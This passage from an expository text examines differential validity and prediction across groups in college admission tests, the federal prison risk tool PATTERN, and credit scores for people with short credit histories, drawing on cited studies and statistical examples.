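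After Hunter, Schmidt and Hunter's 1979 review, researchers largely lost interest in differential validity by race for three decades. The subject returned in 2011, when Berry, Clark and McClure published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of cognitive ability tests, including admission tests. The average correlation between score and later performance was .33 for white test takers, .33 for Asian, .30 for Hispanic and .24 for black test takers. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, give the black–white comparison in each field:

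| Field | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | .34 | .30 | .04 |
| Employment | .19 | .16 | .03 |
| Military | .34 | .17 | .17 |

The overall gap of .09 comes mostly from the military studies. The employment figures partly overlap with the evidence in the previous section because many of the employment studies used the GATB. Berry, Clark and McClure did not have the data to correct for range restriction, which they named as a possible cause of the gaps.

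### How a cutoff lowers a correlation

Range restriction is the shrinking of a correlation among people selected on the score. Hunter, Schmidt and Hunter showed how it could affect two groups differently. Suppose the correlation between score and performance is .5 in both groups, the average black applicant scores one standard deviation below the average white applicant, and an employer hires everyone above a cutoff that 40% of white applicants pass.

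If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the cutoff lies .25 standard deviations above the white average and 1.25 above the black average. About 10% of black applicants pass. Within each group, scores vary less among the people hired than among the applicants. The reduction is larger in the black group, where only the top end of the distribution passes. The standard deviation of scores falls to .56 of its original size among white employees and to .41 among black employees.

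The regression line and the scatter around it stay the same, but the correlation drops because scores now vary less. If u is the standard deviation of scores after selection divided by the standard deviation before it, the correlation among the people selected is

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = .5, the formula gives correlations of .31 for white employees and .23 for black employees. A researcher who saw only the employees would conclude that the test predicts less well for black people. Knowing u for each group would allow the researcher to reverse the calculation and recover .5 for both.

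Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, explain why admitting only some applicants does not change the slope relating test scores to later grades. The slope is the covariance of scores and grades divided by the variance of scores. The standard correction for selection increases both in the same proportion, so the slope stays the same. This holds if the relation is a straight line, the scatter around the line is equally wide at every score, and selection depends only on predictors in the equation. Colleges often don't meet the last condition, because they also read essays and recommendation letters.

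### Could restriction explain the gaps?

Roth and colleagues tested this explanation in four studies. They first applied a single cutoff to the ACT scores of 277,262 students, 60% of whom passed. Among those who passed, the standard deviation of scores fell to 74% of its original value for white students and to 64% for black students. Three sets of job applicants showed a similar pattern.

They then simulated hiring, with the same true validity in both groups. For jobs of medium complexity, they assumed a correlation of .40 and a gap in average scores of .72 standard deviations. When the employer hired the top half of applicants, the correlation among employees was .26 for white people and .21 for black people. When the employer hired 90% of applicants, the correlations still differed by .05. With a true correlation of .30 and a gap in average scores of one standard deviation, the simulated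 correlations were .19 and .14, close to the .19 and .12 that the GATB committee found.

Most of the simulated gaps were between .03 and .07, at least as large as the real ones in education and employment. None was close to the military gap of .17. Roth and colleagues suggest that the armed forces may narrow the range of scores twice, first when they accept recruits and again when they assign high scorers to particular jobs. Another possibility is that tests predict training grades, the usual outcome in military studies, differently from job performance.

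The third study examined the correction itself. A well-known organisation had told the researchers that it corrects every group's correlation using one value of u for all applicants combined. In a simulation where the true correlation was .30 for everyone, this method gave .32 for white employees and .25 for black employees. Using each group's own u gave .30 for both, so the shared u had failed to remove a false difference between the groups.

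Finally, they simulated groups whose true validities did differ. When the true correlations were .40 for white applicants and .35 for black applicants, and half of all applicants were hired, the gap among employees grew from .05 to .08. When the true correlations were .40 for white applicants and .45 for black applicants, the observed ones were .26 and .24, so selection made the test look slightly less valid for black applicants even though it was more valid for them.

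These simulations show that range restriction could produce gaps of the right size, but the result depends on their inputs. The simulations took their true validities from older meta-analyses. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that such estimates systematically overcorrect for range restriction. If the true correlation for simple jobs is .20 instead of .30, the simulated gap is only .02 or .03. The simulations also assume that everyone faces the same strict cutoff. A college that weighs school grades, essays and background may accept a wider range of scores from some groups than a cutoff would allow.

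In *Racial/Ethnic Subgroup Differences in Cognitive Ability Test Range Restriction*, Berry, Cullen and Meyer (2014) used hundreds of studies of more than a million people to check how much selection had narrowed each group's range of scores. In college admissions and civilian employment, selection had narrowed the range about equally for Asian, black, Hispanic and white test takers. In the military, it had narrowed the range more for black than for white test takers, but not by enough to explain the gap in validity there. After correction for range restriction, validities for black and Hispanic test takers were still 11.3% to 18.0% lower than for white test takers.

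This reply is strong because it uses records of selection instead of an assumption about it. Unequal range restriction can look almost exactly like differential validity, but it does not seem to explain most of the gap in the existing studies.

### Grades from different courses

A grade point average (GPA) combines grades from courses that students chose. Some courses are harder or have stricter graders, so a student with a B average in physics may have performed better than one with a B+ average in an easier subject. Testing researchers call this problem criterion contamination, meaning that the recorded outcome partly reflects something other than the performance they want to measure.

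Berry and Sackett (2009), in *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity*, estimated how much this matters, using more than 5 million grades earned by 167,816 students at 41 colleges. They calculated the correlation between SAT scores and grades separately within each course, so they compared only students who had taken the same course. A single grade is a noisy measure, so they then estimated the correlation for a composite of as many grades as a typical GPA contains. For n grades, it is

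nr / √(n + n(n − 1)c)

where r is the test's correlation with one grade and c is the correlation between two grades earned by the same student. If both are .4, a composite of ten grades has a correlation of .59 with the test.

In the actual data, after correction for range restriction, SAT scores correlated .51 with cumulative GPA and .67 with the composite of same-course grades. The method is imperfect because the records did not separate sections of a course taught in the same year, and some instructors may grade more strictly than others.

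These figures describe overall prediction and don't compare groups. Course choice could easily distort such a comparison. Suppose that in two groups academic performance rises by .5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of SAT score. In the first group, high scorers choose harder courses, which lowers their grades by .2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score. In the second, course choice is unrelated to scores. The slope for grades is then .3 in the first group and .5 in the second, and the correlations are .33 and .50. The test appears much less valid for the first group because its high scorers took harder courses. Course choice can also hide a real difference, if high scorers take harder courses in the group for which the test is more valid.

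### Correcting for both problems

Researchers have corrected SAT data for range restriction and course choice together, with conflicting results. Berry, Sackett and Sund (2013), in *The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity*, used data on more than 140,000 students and corrected for range restriction within each racial group. The correction widened the validity gaps, which means the uncorrected correlations had understated how much less valid the SAT was for black and Hispanic students. They also calculated that the gaps imply larger differences in regression slopes.

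Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel reached a different result six years later in *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* (2019), a study of 363,004 students at 107 institutions. After both corrections, the SAT's validity for first-year performance did not differ significantly between black and white students or between Hispanic and white students. The difference in validity between black and white students was significant for performance over four years.

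A small sample is unlikely to explain the non-significant result. Black students made up 7% of the sample in *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA*, a College Board study by Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2024). At that share, Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel would have had about 25,000 black students, and they would probably have detected a gap of .05 even with the uncertainty that corrections add. So the first-year gap in their data was probably small, and the disagreement with the 2013 study is real.

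Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers correct for range restriction, because they have to decide whose scores count as unrestricted. Berry and Sackett corrected the same correlation between SAT scores and cumulative GPA in two ways. It was .42 when they used the applicants to each college as the reference group and .51 when they used everyone who took the SAT, a difference larger than most of the racial gaps in dispute.

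The choice also affects comparisons between groups. In the ACT data that Roth and colleagues used, scores had a standard deviation of 4.37 among white test takers and 3.76 among black test takers before any cutoff. If both groups have the same regression line and scatter, and the correlation is .50 for white test takers, it will be .44 for black test takers. Correcting each group's correlation to that group's own full spread would therefore leave a gap, even though a given score predicts the same grades in both groups. This cannot fully explain the 2013 result, because those researchers also found that slopes would differ. But it does mean that corrected correlations still have the weaknesses that make regression lines the better comparison.

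If a test measured black students' abilities less well, it should predict their first-year performance less well too. A difference in prediction that appears only in four-year performance suggests that something during college causes it, such as diverging majors, unequal support or students leaving.

Students with poor grades are more likely to leave college, which could distort the results. This is selection on the outcome, which changes the slope as well as the correlation, as the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains. In Marini and colleagues' data on students who entered college in 2018, 70% of underrepresented minority students (mostly black and Hispanic) still had grades to analyse in the fourth year, compared with 77% of other students.

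In those data, however, the uncorrected correlation between SAT scores and GPA stayed nearly the same for both groups. It was .30 for both in the first year, and .30 for minority students and .28 for other students by the fourth. These results do not control for course choice, and they combine black and Hispanic students, so they cannot establish whether a black–white difference emerges over time. They do make it harder to attribute such a difference to student departures alone.

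The corrections can make a large difference to the results for Asian students. In the 2011 meta-analysis, the average observed correlations were the same for Asian and white test takers. After Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel corrected for range restriction and course choice, the SAT was significantly less valid for Asian students than for white students, both in the first year and over four years.

### Who does better than predicted

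Admissions officers act on predicted performance, so the direction of errors matters more to applicants than the correlation. The College Board, which owns the SAT, regularly publishes both. In *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) analysed the first-year grades of 223,858 students at 171 colleges. At each college, they fitted one line to all students and compared its predictions with each group's actual GPA. In the table, a positive error means that students earned higher grades than predicted. GPA runs from 0 to about 4.

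| Group | Correlation, SAT | Correlation, school grades | Error, SAT | Error, school grades | Error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | .56 | .53 | +.12 | +.06 | +.09 |
| Men | .51 | .51 | −.16 | −.08 | −.11 |
| Asian | .55 | .50 | +.02 | +.08 | +.03 |
| Black | .44 | .44 | −.13 | −.18 | −.10 |
| Hispanic | .47 | .47 | −.04 | −.10 | −.05 |
| White | .50 | .57 | +.04 | +.05 | +.03 |

By Cleary's definition, the SAT is biased against women because it predicts lower grades than they earn, even though its scores correlate more strongly with women's grades than with men's. To explain this underprediction, researchers have proposed that women take different courses, choose different majors or study harder. Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel expected that controlling for course choice would shrink the difference in validity between the sexes, but the difference grew.

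For black and Hispanic students, the errors are in the opposite direction, as they were for black employees in the GATB studies. The SAT predicts higher grades than these students earn, and school grades overpredict by more. A college that drops the SAT and uses only school grades would therefore make larger errors in these students' favour. Using both measures reduces the error for black students to a tenth of a grade point.

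In these data, the correlations also differ more between groups for school grades than for the SAT, although much of the debate about race and prediction concerns the tests. The black–white gap is .13 for school grades and .06 for the SAT. Marini and colleagues found a similar contrast among 2018 entrants, where the corrected first-year correlations for minority and other students were .52 and .59 for school grades and .50 and .52 for the SAT.

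### Differences between colleges and high schools

National averages can hide differences between colleges. Aguinis and colleagues looked for such differences in data from 176 colleges, collected between 2006 and 2008. They compared women and men (477,769 students), black and white students (334,106), and Hispanic and white students (344,499). For each entering class, they fitted the kind of regression described for the GATB, with school grades and three SAT sections as predictors, and allowed the intercept and slopes to differ by group. They then tested whether those group differences varied from class to class more than chance would produce.

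Aguinis and colleagues found that differential prediction varied across colleges, even after they allowed for sample size, range restriction, the share of students in each group, and the average and spread of each group's scores. They conclude that findings about differential prediction do not generalize across colleges. If they are right, a college cannot rely on the national pattern to know how its own predictions err.

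Dahlke (2019) disputes this in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*. He developed new measures of the size of prediction errors and found that the differences by race and sex do generalize in college admissions.

The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "generalize" can refer to either the size or the direction of an error. Suppose a test overpredicts black students' GPA by .15 on average, and the error has a standard deviation of .05 across colleges. The test then overpredicts at almost every college, though by quite different amounts. If the standard deviation were .15, the test would underpredict at about one college in six, and the national average would be a poor guide to individual colleges. Aguinis and colleagues tested whether the error varies across colleges by more than chance, which could be true in either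 case.

Differential prediction may depend as much on students' high schools as on their colleges. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, followed students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, they found no differential prediction by race among students from the same high school, but tests overpredicted grades more for students from schools with larger shares of black and Hispanic students.

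An example shows how this can look like a racial difference. Suppose two high schools each send 100 students to a college. At the first school, 80 of them are black or Hispanic, and every student earns a GPA .2 below the one predicted. At the second, 20 are black or Hispanic, and the predictions are right for everyone. Across both schools, black and Hispanic students fall short of their predictions by .16 on average and other students by .04. A researcher who did not record the high school would find a racial difference of .12, although there is none within either school.

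In that example, P(Y | X, A) differs from P(Y | X) when X is the test score alone, but not when X also includes the high school. Whether differential subgroup validity exists, and how to remedy it, therefore depend on which features researchers measure. A model with a separate line for each racial group would predict grades that are too low for black students from the second school and too high for white students from the first. A model that included the high school would make neither error. The example covers only New York City, but national studies that leave out the high school cannot rule out the same explanation.

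### Selective and public colleges

Hundreds of colleges made test scores optional before 2020, and most of the rest followed during the COVID-19 pandemic. By March 2025, eight of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) had announced that they would require tests again. *A Validation Review of the SAT and ACT* (2025), which covers 72 articles, finds both tests psychometrically strong but questions the validity of the decisions colleges base on them, especially for racial minorities and disadvantaged students. Much of the recent evidence addresses two separate questions: how well the tests predict overall, and whether they predict equally well for different groups.

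Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, studied both, using students who entered several of these colleges between 2017 and 2023. For overall prediction, they found that among students of similar backgrounds, those who scored 1600 on the SAT earned a first-year GPA .43 higher than those who scored 1200. Having a high school GPA of 4.0 rather than 3.2 predicted a first-year GPA less than .1 higher. At a rate of .43 per 400 SAT points, the .12 by which the SAT underpredicts women's grades nationally would be equivalent to about 110 points. The College Board calls its prediction errors minor, but a difference of that size might matter to an applicant close to the borderline.

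They checked for calibration by group, meaning whether students with the same score earned the same grades regardless of their type of high school, family income, race, or whether their parents had attended college. The tests did not underpredict grades for any of the disadvantaged groups. Students from underrepresented minorities earned slightly lower grades than others with the same scores. The difference was statistically significant and in the same direction as in the national studies.

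Selection is a bigger concern at these colleges than at most others. Applicants admitted with low scores usually have another strength that impressed the admissions office. If that strength also leads to good grades, low scorers at the college will do better than low scorers in general, and the line relating scores to grades will be too flat. Friedman and colleagues point out that this would not affect their comparison of groups as long as the unrecorded strengths are related to test scores in the same way in each group. They cannot confirm this from their data, and a college that looks for different strengths in applicants from different backgrounds would violate that condition. It is safest to conclude only that the tests do not underpredict grades for the disadvantaged students these colleges admit.

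In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026) studied a large urban system and found nearly the reverse of the Ivy-Plus result on overall prediction. Among students who entered between 2010 and 2019, a one-standard-deviation difference in high school GPA predicted graduation within six years four to six times as strongly as the same difference in SAT scores. When they forecast outcomes for 2020 to 2024, models using school grades alone lost relatively little accuracy.

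The different outcomes explain some of the conflict, since finishing a degree takes persistence as well as academic skill. The type of college also explains some of it. In Marini and colleagues' 2019 data, the SAT predicted first-year grades better than school grades did at colleges that admitted under a quarter of applicants (.61 against .49), while school grades were the better predictor at colleges that admitted over three-quarters (.56 against .48). Nearly everyone at the most selective colleges has excellent school grades, so those grades are little help in predicting who will do best.

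Joyce and colleagues compare predictors for all students together, so their result doesn't show whether either measure works equally well for each group. The measure that predicts best overall can still make the largest errors for a minority group. In the 2019 College Board data, school grades correlated slightly more strongly with first-year GPA than SAT scores did (.53 versus .51), but they overpredicted black students' GPA by more.

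## The federal prison tool PATTERN and reoffending

The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to estimate how likely each person it holds is to reoffend. It held 154,093 people at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The US Justice Department has published several comparisons of PATTERN scores with later arrests. Prisons eventually release most people, whatever their risk scores, so these comparisons can cover the whole range of scores. They avoid the range restriction that complicates studies of admission tests, which arises because colleges, like employers, learn outcomes only for the people they select. The main weakness of these comparisons is that they use new arrests as an imperfect measure of new crimes.

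### What the score decides

The First Step Act of 2018 requires a risk assessment for everyone in federal prison. According to *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022), researchers developed and tested PATTERN on records of 222,970 people who left prison between 2009 and 2015. PATTERN has four scales, one for general and one for violent recidivism in each sex. General recidivism means a return to federal custody or a new arrest within three years of release. Arrests for traffic offences don't count, except for drunk driving. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for a violent offence.

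Each scale adds up points for age, criminal record and conduct in prison. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points, the longest criminal history adds 40, and completing 11 or more programmes subtracts 12. Cutoffs sort the totals into minimum, low, medium and high risk. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, shows that a prisoner's final level is the higher of the general and violent levels.

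Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two assessments, which adds 60 days over a year. Generally, only people at minimum or low risk can use their credits to leave early, so the cutoff between low and medium risk matters far more to prisoners than the other two cutoffs. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2024) counts 17,381 people released through credits by the end of January 2024.

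### Separate scales for men and women

Among people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women recidivated within three years. The women had shorter criminal records, which a common scale would take into account, so this difference alone doesn't justify separate scales. The argument for separate scales is that women recidivate less than men *with the same score*. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found this in 2016 for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a federal tool that scores men and women alike. According to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the tool strongly predicted arrests for both sexes but overestimated women's likelihood of recidivism. *Comparing meters to yards*, a study of 241,596 young people in ten states, found that supposedly gender-neutral tools often put girls in too high a risk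 category, and that developing the scales separately solved the problem.

PATTERN's general scales for men and women give some features different weights, so they differ by more than a constant. Criminal history adds up to 40 points on both, but a current violent offence adds 5 points for men and 1 for women, while a high school diploma subtracts 2 points for men and 6 for women. A 28-year-old man with seven criminal history points, a diploma, no history of violence or escape, no need for drug treatment, a clean prison record and no completed programmes scores 44 on the general scale, which is medium risk. A woman of the same age and record scores 33, which is low risk. Both are low risk on the violent scale, so the difference on the general scale means that only the woman qualifies for the extra credit.

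Men and women in the same PATTERN general risk category recidivate at similar rates. In the 2019 group, 31.4% of low-risk men and 33.7% of low-risk women recidivated, as did 58.9% of medium-risk men and 55.8% of medium-risk women. The rates differ more on the violent scale. In its high-risk category, 21.4% of women had a new violent arrest, compared with 38.7% of men. The women's rate was close to that of medium-risk men (21.1%), but it is uncertain because only 56 women were in the high-risk category.

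The best-known ruling on gender in risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by sentencing him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that took gender into account. The court disagreed. It reasoned that including gender made the scores more accurate, and found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. However, Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the usual ground for challenging a rule that treats men and women differently, and a state court's decision does not bind the federal prison system.

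### Similar rankings, different risks

The First Step Act also requires an annual check of PATTERN's accuracy and racial neutrality. The most recent is the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. It covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women released in the 2019 fiscal year. The Bureau did not begin using PATTERN until 2020, so the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records, and the scores could not have influenced how anyone treated these people.

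The study measures accuracy in two ways. The first is the AUC, the measure of ranking used earlier for the Broward County defendants. An AUC of .5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The second adapts the regression test that the GATB committee used to yes/no outcomes. It estimates how far each group's recidivism rate differs from that of white people of the same sex with the same score.

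The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points. A negative gap means PATTERN overpredicts a group's recidivism relative to white people's, and a positive gap means it underpredicts. Gaps marked with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

| Group | General: AUC | General: gap | Violent: AUC | Violent: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | .80 | – | .79 | – |
| Black men | .75 | −6.6 | .74 | +4.9 |
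| Hispanic men | .77 | −4.3 | .76 | +1.3 |
| Native American men | .73 | +12.5 | .71 | +1.4* |
| Asian men | .86 | −9.3 | .83 | −2.1* |
| White women | .78 | – | .71 | – |
| Black women | .78 | −7.9 | .81 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic women | .76 | −4.4 | .72 | +0.9* |
| Native American women | .73 | +11.1 | .63 | +2.2* |
| Asian women | .86 | −9.9* | .72 | −3.3* |

The figures for Asian women are unreliable because there were only 96 of them, and one had a new violent arrest. PATTERN does not attach a probability to each score, so the gaps only show how groups compare with each other. The same gap could equally be described as underpredicting general recidivism for white women or overpredicting it for black women.

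The general scale ranks women by risk about equally well among black women and among white women. Their average scores were nearly the same, 20.5 and 20.3, but 26.6% of the black women recidivated, compared with 34.2% of the white women. Each group's AUC does not reflect this difference because it only compares people within that group. If the Bureau added six points to every black woman's score, their ranking and AUC would not change, but some of them would cross the cutoff into medium risk.

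The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) calculated how many points would remove each gap in prediction among people released in 2014 and 2015. Black women's general scores would have had to fall by 6.1 points, about as much as a woman's score drops when she turns 30. Native American women's scores would have had to rise by 15.9 points.

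Because of these errors, the same risk category can correspond to very different recidivism rates in different groups. Among men released in 2019, 56.0% of Native Americans in the low-risk category recidivated, slightly more than the 55.3% of black men in the medium-risk category, but only the low-risk category was on the favourable side of the general cutoff.

The average gaps also understate the error near the cutoff. In the regression, black women's odds of general recidivism are .63 times those of white women with the same score. The expected rate for black women is therefore about 3% at a score where 5% of white women recidivate, and 39% at a score where 50% do. This makes the gap widest in the middle of the scale, where the cutoff lies. In the 2014–15 data, 54% of white women at the cutoff recidivated, compared with about 44% of black and Hispanic women, although the average gaps were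 less than six percentage points.

PATTERN assigns each person the higher of their general and violent risk levels, so its underprediction of violent recidivism for black people does not offset its overprediction on the general scale. Of the 1,014 women at medium or high risk overall, 967 were at that level because of their general score.

PATTERN also does worse for black men than for white men on both measures from an older dispute over the risk tool COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its false positive rate was higher for black defendants. Other researchers replied that black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at similar rates. No useful tool can equalise every such measure when groups recidivate at different rates, so much of the argument was about which measure to prefer. Among men who did not recidivate, PATTERN's general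 scale rated 41% of black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. Among men with those ratings, 66% of black men and 72% of white men recidivated.

### Rearrest as a label

A gap in recorded reoffending between groups with the same score could come from using arrests as the label. Suppose 40% of people with a certain score commit a new crime in each of two groups, but police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 80% in the other. The recorded rates are then 24% and 32%, so the tool seems to underpredict for the more heavily policed group by eight percentage points relative to the other, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

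This could account for some of the 4.9-point gap in violent recidivism for black men. It cannot explain the gap on the general scale, which runs in the opposite direction. If heavier policing inflates black people's recorded recidivism, the general scale overpredicts their actual reoffending by more than the table shows. This weakens the case that biased arrests after release are the main cause of the gaps, because police have the most discretion over minor offences, and only the general label includes those.

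Returns to custody may matter too. Federal courts can send people back to prison for breaking the rules of supervision, such as by failing a drug test, and the chance of this depends partly on how closely an officer watches them. In the 2019 group, 62% of white women and 52% of black women had a drug problem on record and had not completed treatment. If white women went back to prison more often for drug use, their general recidivism could be higher than black women's at the same score, even with no difference in other crimes. This is a guess, because the 2024 study does not report returns and arrests separately.

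Overprediction would arise more directly if arrest records overstated black people's past offending, as in Corbett-Davies and Goel's drug example. PATTERN gives criminal history more points than anything else. This explanation fits black men better than black women. 12% of black men were in the lowest criminal history category, compared with 33% of white men, but black women were more likely than white women to be in it (49% against 38%). Black women's extra points came from other items, such as past violence and prison discipline. Among black women, 34% had at least one disciplinary report, compared with 25% of white women. If staff punish black women more readily for the same behaviour, those reports would overstate their risk.

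PATTERN may score some Native Americans too low because their recorded criminal histories are incomplete. The National Institute of Justice notes that tribal reservations reportedly did not have to submit arrest records to the national system until recently. Federal courts also try serious crimes on reservations that would otherwise go to state courts, so Native Americans in federal prison may differ from other federal prisoners in ways PATTERN's items do not measure.

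The gap for black men has grown quickly. On the general scale it was half a point, and not significant, among people released in 2014 and 2015. It rose to 2.1 points for those released in 2016, 3.0 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019. The researchers applied the same scoring rules to every group, so something else must have changed, such as conduct, policing, supervision or the mix of people leaving prison. The pandemic also fell within the 2019 group's three-year follow-up and may have altered arrests. Changes over time explain less of the gap for black women, which was already 5.8 points in the earliest group.

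### Attempts to repair the tool

Critics objected to PATTERN from the start. Gotsch (2019), speaking for The Sentencing Project, a research and advocacy group, told the Justice Department that she understood the tool to be a work in progress. After public comments, the developers dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, two items they believed worsened racial disparities. They also added items that prisoners can change, such as the time since their last disciplinary report.

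Reviewers then found errors in the data behind the tool. Correcting them changed the weights for 37 of 60 possible answers and led to the current version, 1.3. A separate check compared the risk levels prison staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program, and the two differed for over 20% of prisoners. NPR's *Flaws plague tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (January 2022) reported that 14,000 people still needed re-evaluation. The racial gaps were substantially the same before and after the corrections.

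In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cutoffs between low and medium risk on the general scales. For women, medium risk now starts at 39 points instead of 35. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that the change made more people eligible for the extra credits and reduced racial disparities in eligibility, except between white and Hispanic women, where the ratio stayed the same.

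The error rates show a similar effect. Between the 2017 and 2019 groups, the general scale's false positive rate fell from 50% to 41% for black men and from 24% to 19% for white men. On the violent scale, where the cutoffs stayed the same, the rates hardly changed, so the new general cutoffs probably caused the drop. But black men who did not recidivate were still about twice as likely as white men to be placed above low risk. With the change, the share of recidivists whom the general scale placed at minimum or low risk also rose, from 14% to 23% among black men and from 28% to 37% among white men.

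Moving a common cutoff cannot remove differential prediction, because people with the same score still get the same risk level. WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released from prison* reported at the time that PATTERN continued to overestimate black women's recidivism, and the later data confirm this.

Outside experts and advocates whom the department consulted in 2022 suggested deeper changes, such as counting convictions instead of arrests, giving old offences less weight, and reconsidering several disciplinary items. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions. The National Institute of Justice hopes that using these data will reduce some of the gaps, but it could also widen them. If arrests of black people lead to conviction less often than arrests of white people, black people's recorded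 recidivism will fall more than white people's, and the present scores will overpredict it further. Any improvement would have to come from refitting the tool's points to predict reconviction. Reconviction data would still omit crimes for which police arrested nobody.

The National Institute of Justice's consultants also tried adjusting the items that contributed most to the gaps. This helped in some comparisons, but a change that lowers scores for one group can worsen the error for another. PATTERN's errors for black and Native American people, for example, are in opposite directions. Separate scales by race would probably predict more accurately, as separate scales by sex do. But US courts scrutinise racial classifications more strictly than those based on sex, and the Institute warns that using race would raise equal protection concerns.

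The Act requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", and the Institute calls differential prediction its leading concern about PATTERN. The Institute's next study was to cover people released in the 2020 fiscal year, the first who could have earned extra credits because of their scores. In January 2026, the August 2024 study was still the latest PATTERN revalidation listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page. The credit scheme continues, and in September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to manage it.

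## Credit scores for people with short credit histories

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to fall seriously behind on a debt, usually at least 90 days late within two years. Credit bureaus collect records from lenders, and scoring companies fit a model that predicts default from those records. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, list five main inputs: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past missed payments, current balances and use of available credit, and the mix of loan types. US law prohibits using race in the model, and scoring companies also leave out income.

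A score built this way is based on little data if a person has seldom borrowed. Suppose two people each miss 2% of their payments in the long run. The first has 200 payments on file and will typically have missed between two and six, for a recorded rate of 1% to 3%. The second has only 20 payments on file. He has a two-thirds chance of having missed none and a one-third chance of having missed at least one, which would put his recorded rate at 5% or more. Neither outcome reflects his long-run rate well. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business explains that one or two small lapses can do outsized damage to the score of someone with a short, or "thin", file.

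Statisticians call this kind of error noise. It makes some people's scores too high and others' too low, whereas biased arrest records overstate one group's offending. Noise in a score also flattens the regression line, as unreliability does in a job test, while range restriction lowers the correlation but leaves the line unchanged.

### Measuring accuracy for rejected applicants

Blattner and Nelson combined the credit reports of about 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, with property records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and put all minorities in one group, which could hide differences between, for example, black and Asian applicants. Their low-income group was the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, as estimated by the credit bureau. Random errors in assigning people to these groups may have made the measured gaps smaller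 than the true ones.

The study covers mortgage applicants. Lenders rejected more than half of them, so nobody can observe whether those applicants would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether each applicant, accepted or rejected, fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. About 91% of rejected applicants had a credit account during that time.

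Falling behind on other loans is an informative but rough substitute for falling behind on a mortgage. Among approved applicants, whose mortgage payments are on record, 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of everyone else. But nearly two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgages did not fall 90 days behind on any other loan.

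Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUC was .863 for non-minority applicants and .805 for minority applicants, and .868 for higher-income applicants and .787 for low-income applicants. They describe these gaps as drops of 7% and 9%. Relative to the score's improvement over random guessing, which has an AUC of .5, the drops are 16% and 22%.

The slope was also flatter for minority applicants. A score 100 points higher was associated with about 63% lower odds of default for them, compared with about 78% lower odds for non-minority applicants. The same score can therefore correspond to different default rates in different groups. In simulations, Blattner and Nelson reproduced this pattern with noise alone, with no systematic error against either group, as long as the groups' true risks had different distributions.

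### Refitting the model for each group

The lower accuracy for disadvantaged borrowers may arise because the scoring model mostly reflects majority borrowers, who supply most of the data, or because disadvantaged borrowers' credit reports contain less information about future default. If the first explanation is right, predictions for minority borrowers should improve when the model is fitted only to them or to data that weights both groups equally.

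Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, of whom 23% were minority and 28% low-income. One was a logistic regression, a standard equation for predicting yes/no outcomes, with 35 features. The most accurate was XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, with 219 features. The table compares the pooled models with separate and reweighted ones. Each gap is the difference in AUC between minority and non-minority applicants, or between low-income and higher-income applicants.

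| Model | Training | Minority AUC | Gap | Low-income AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Pooled | .786 | .049 | .756 | .082 |
| Logistic regression | Separate by group | .787 | .047 | .759 | .082 |
| Logistic regression | Groups weighted equally | .786 | .048 | .757 | .080 |
| XGBoost | Pooled | .840 | .047 | .814 | .077 |
| XGBoost | Separate by group | .839 | .048 | .814 | .074 |
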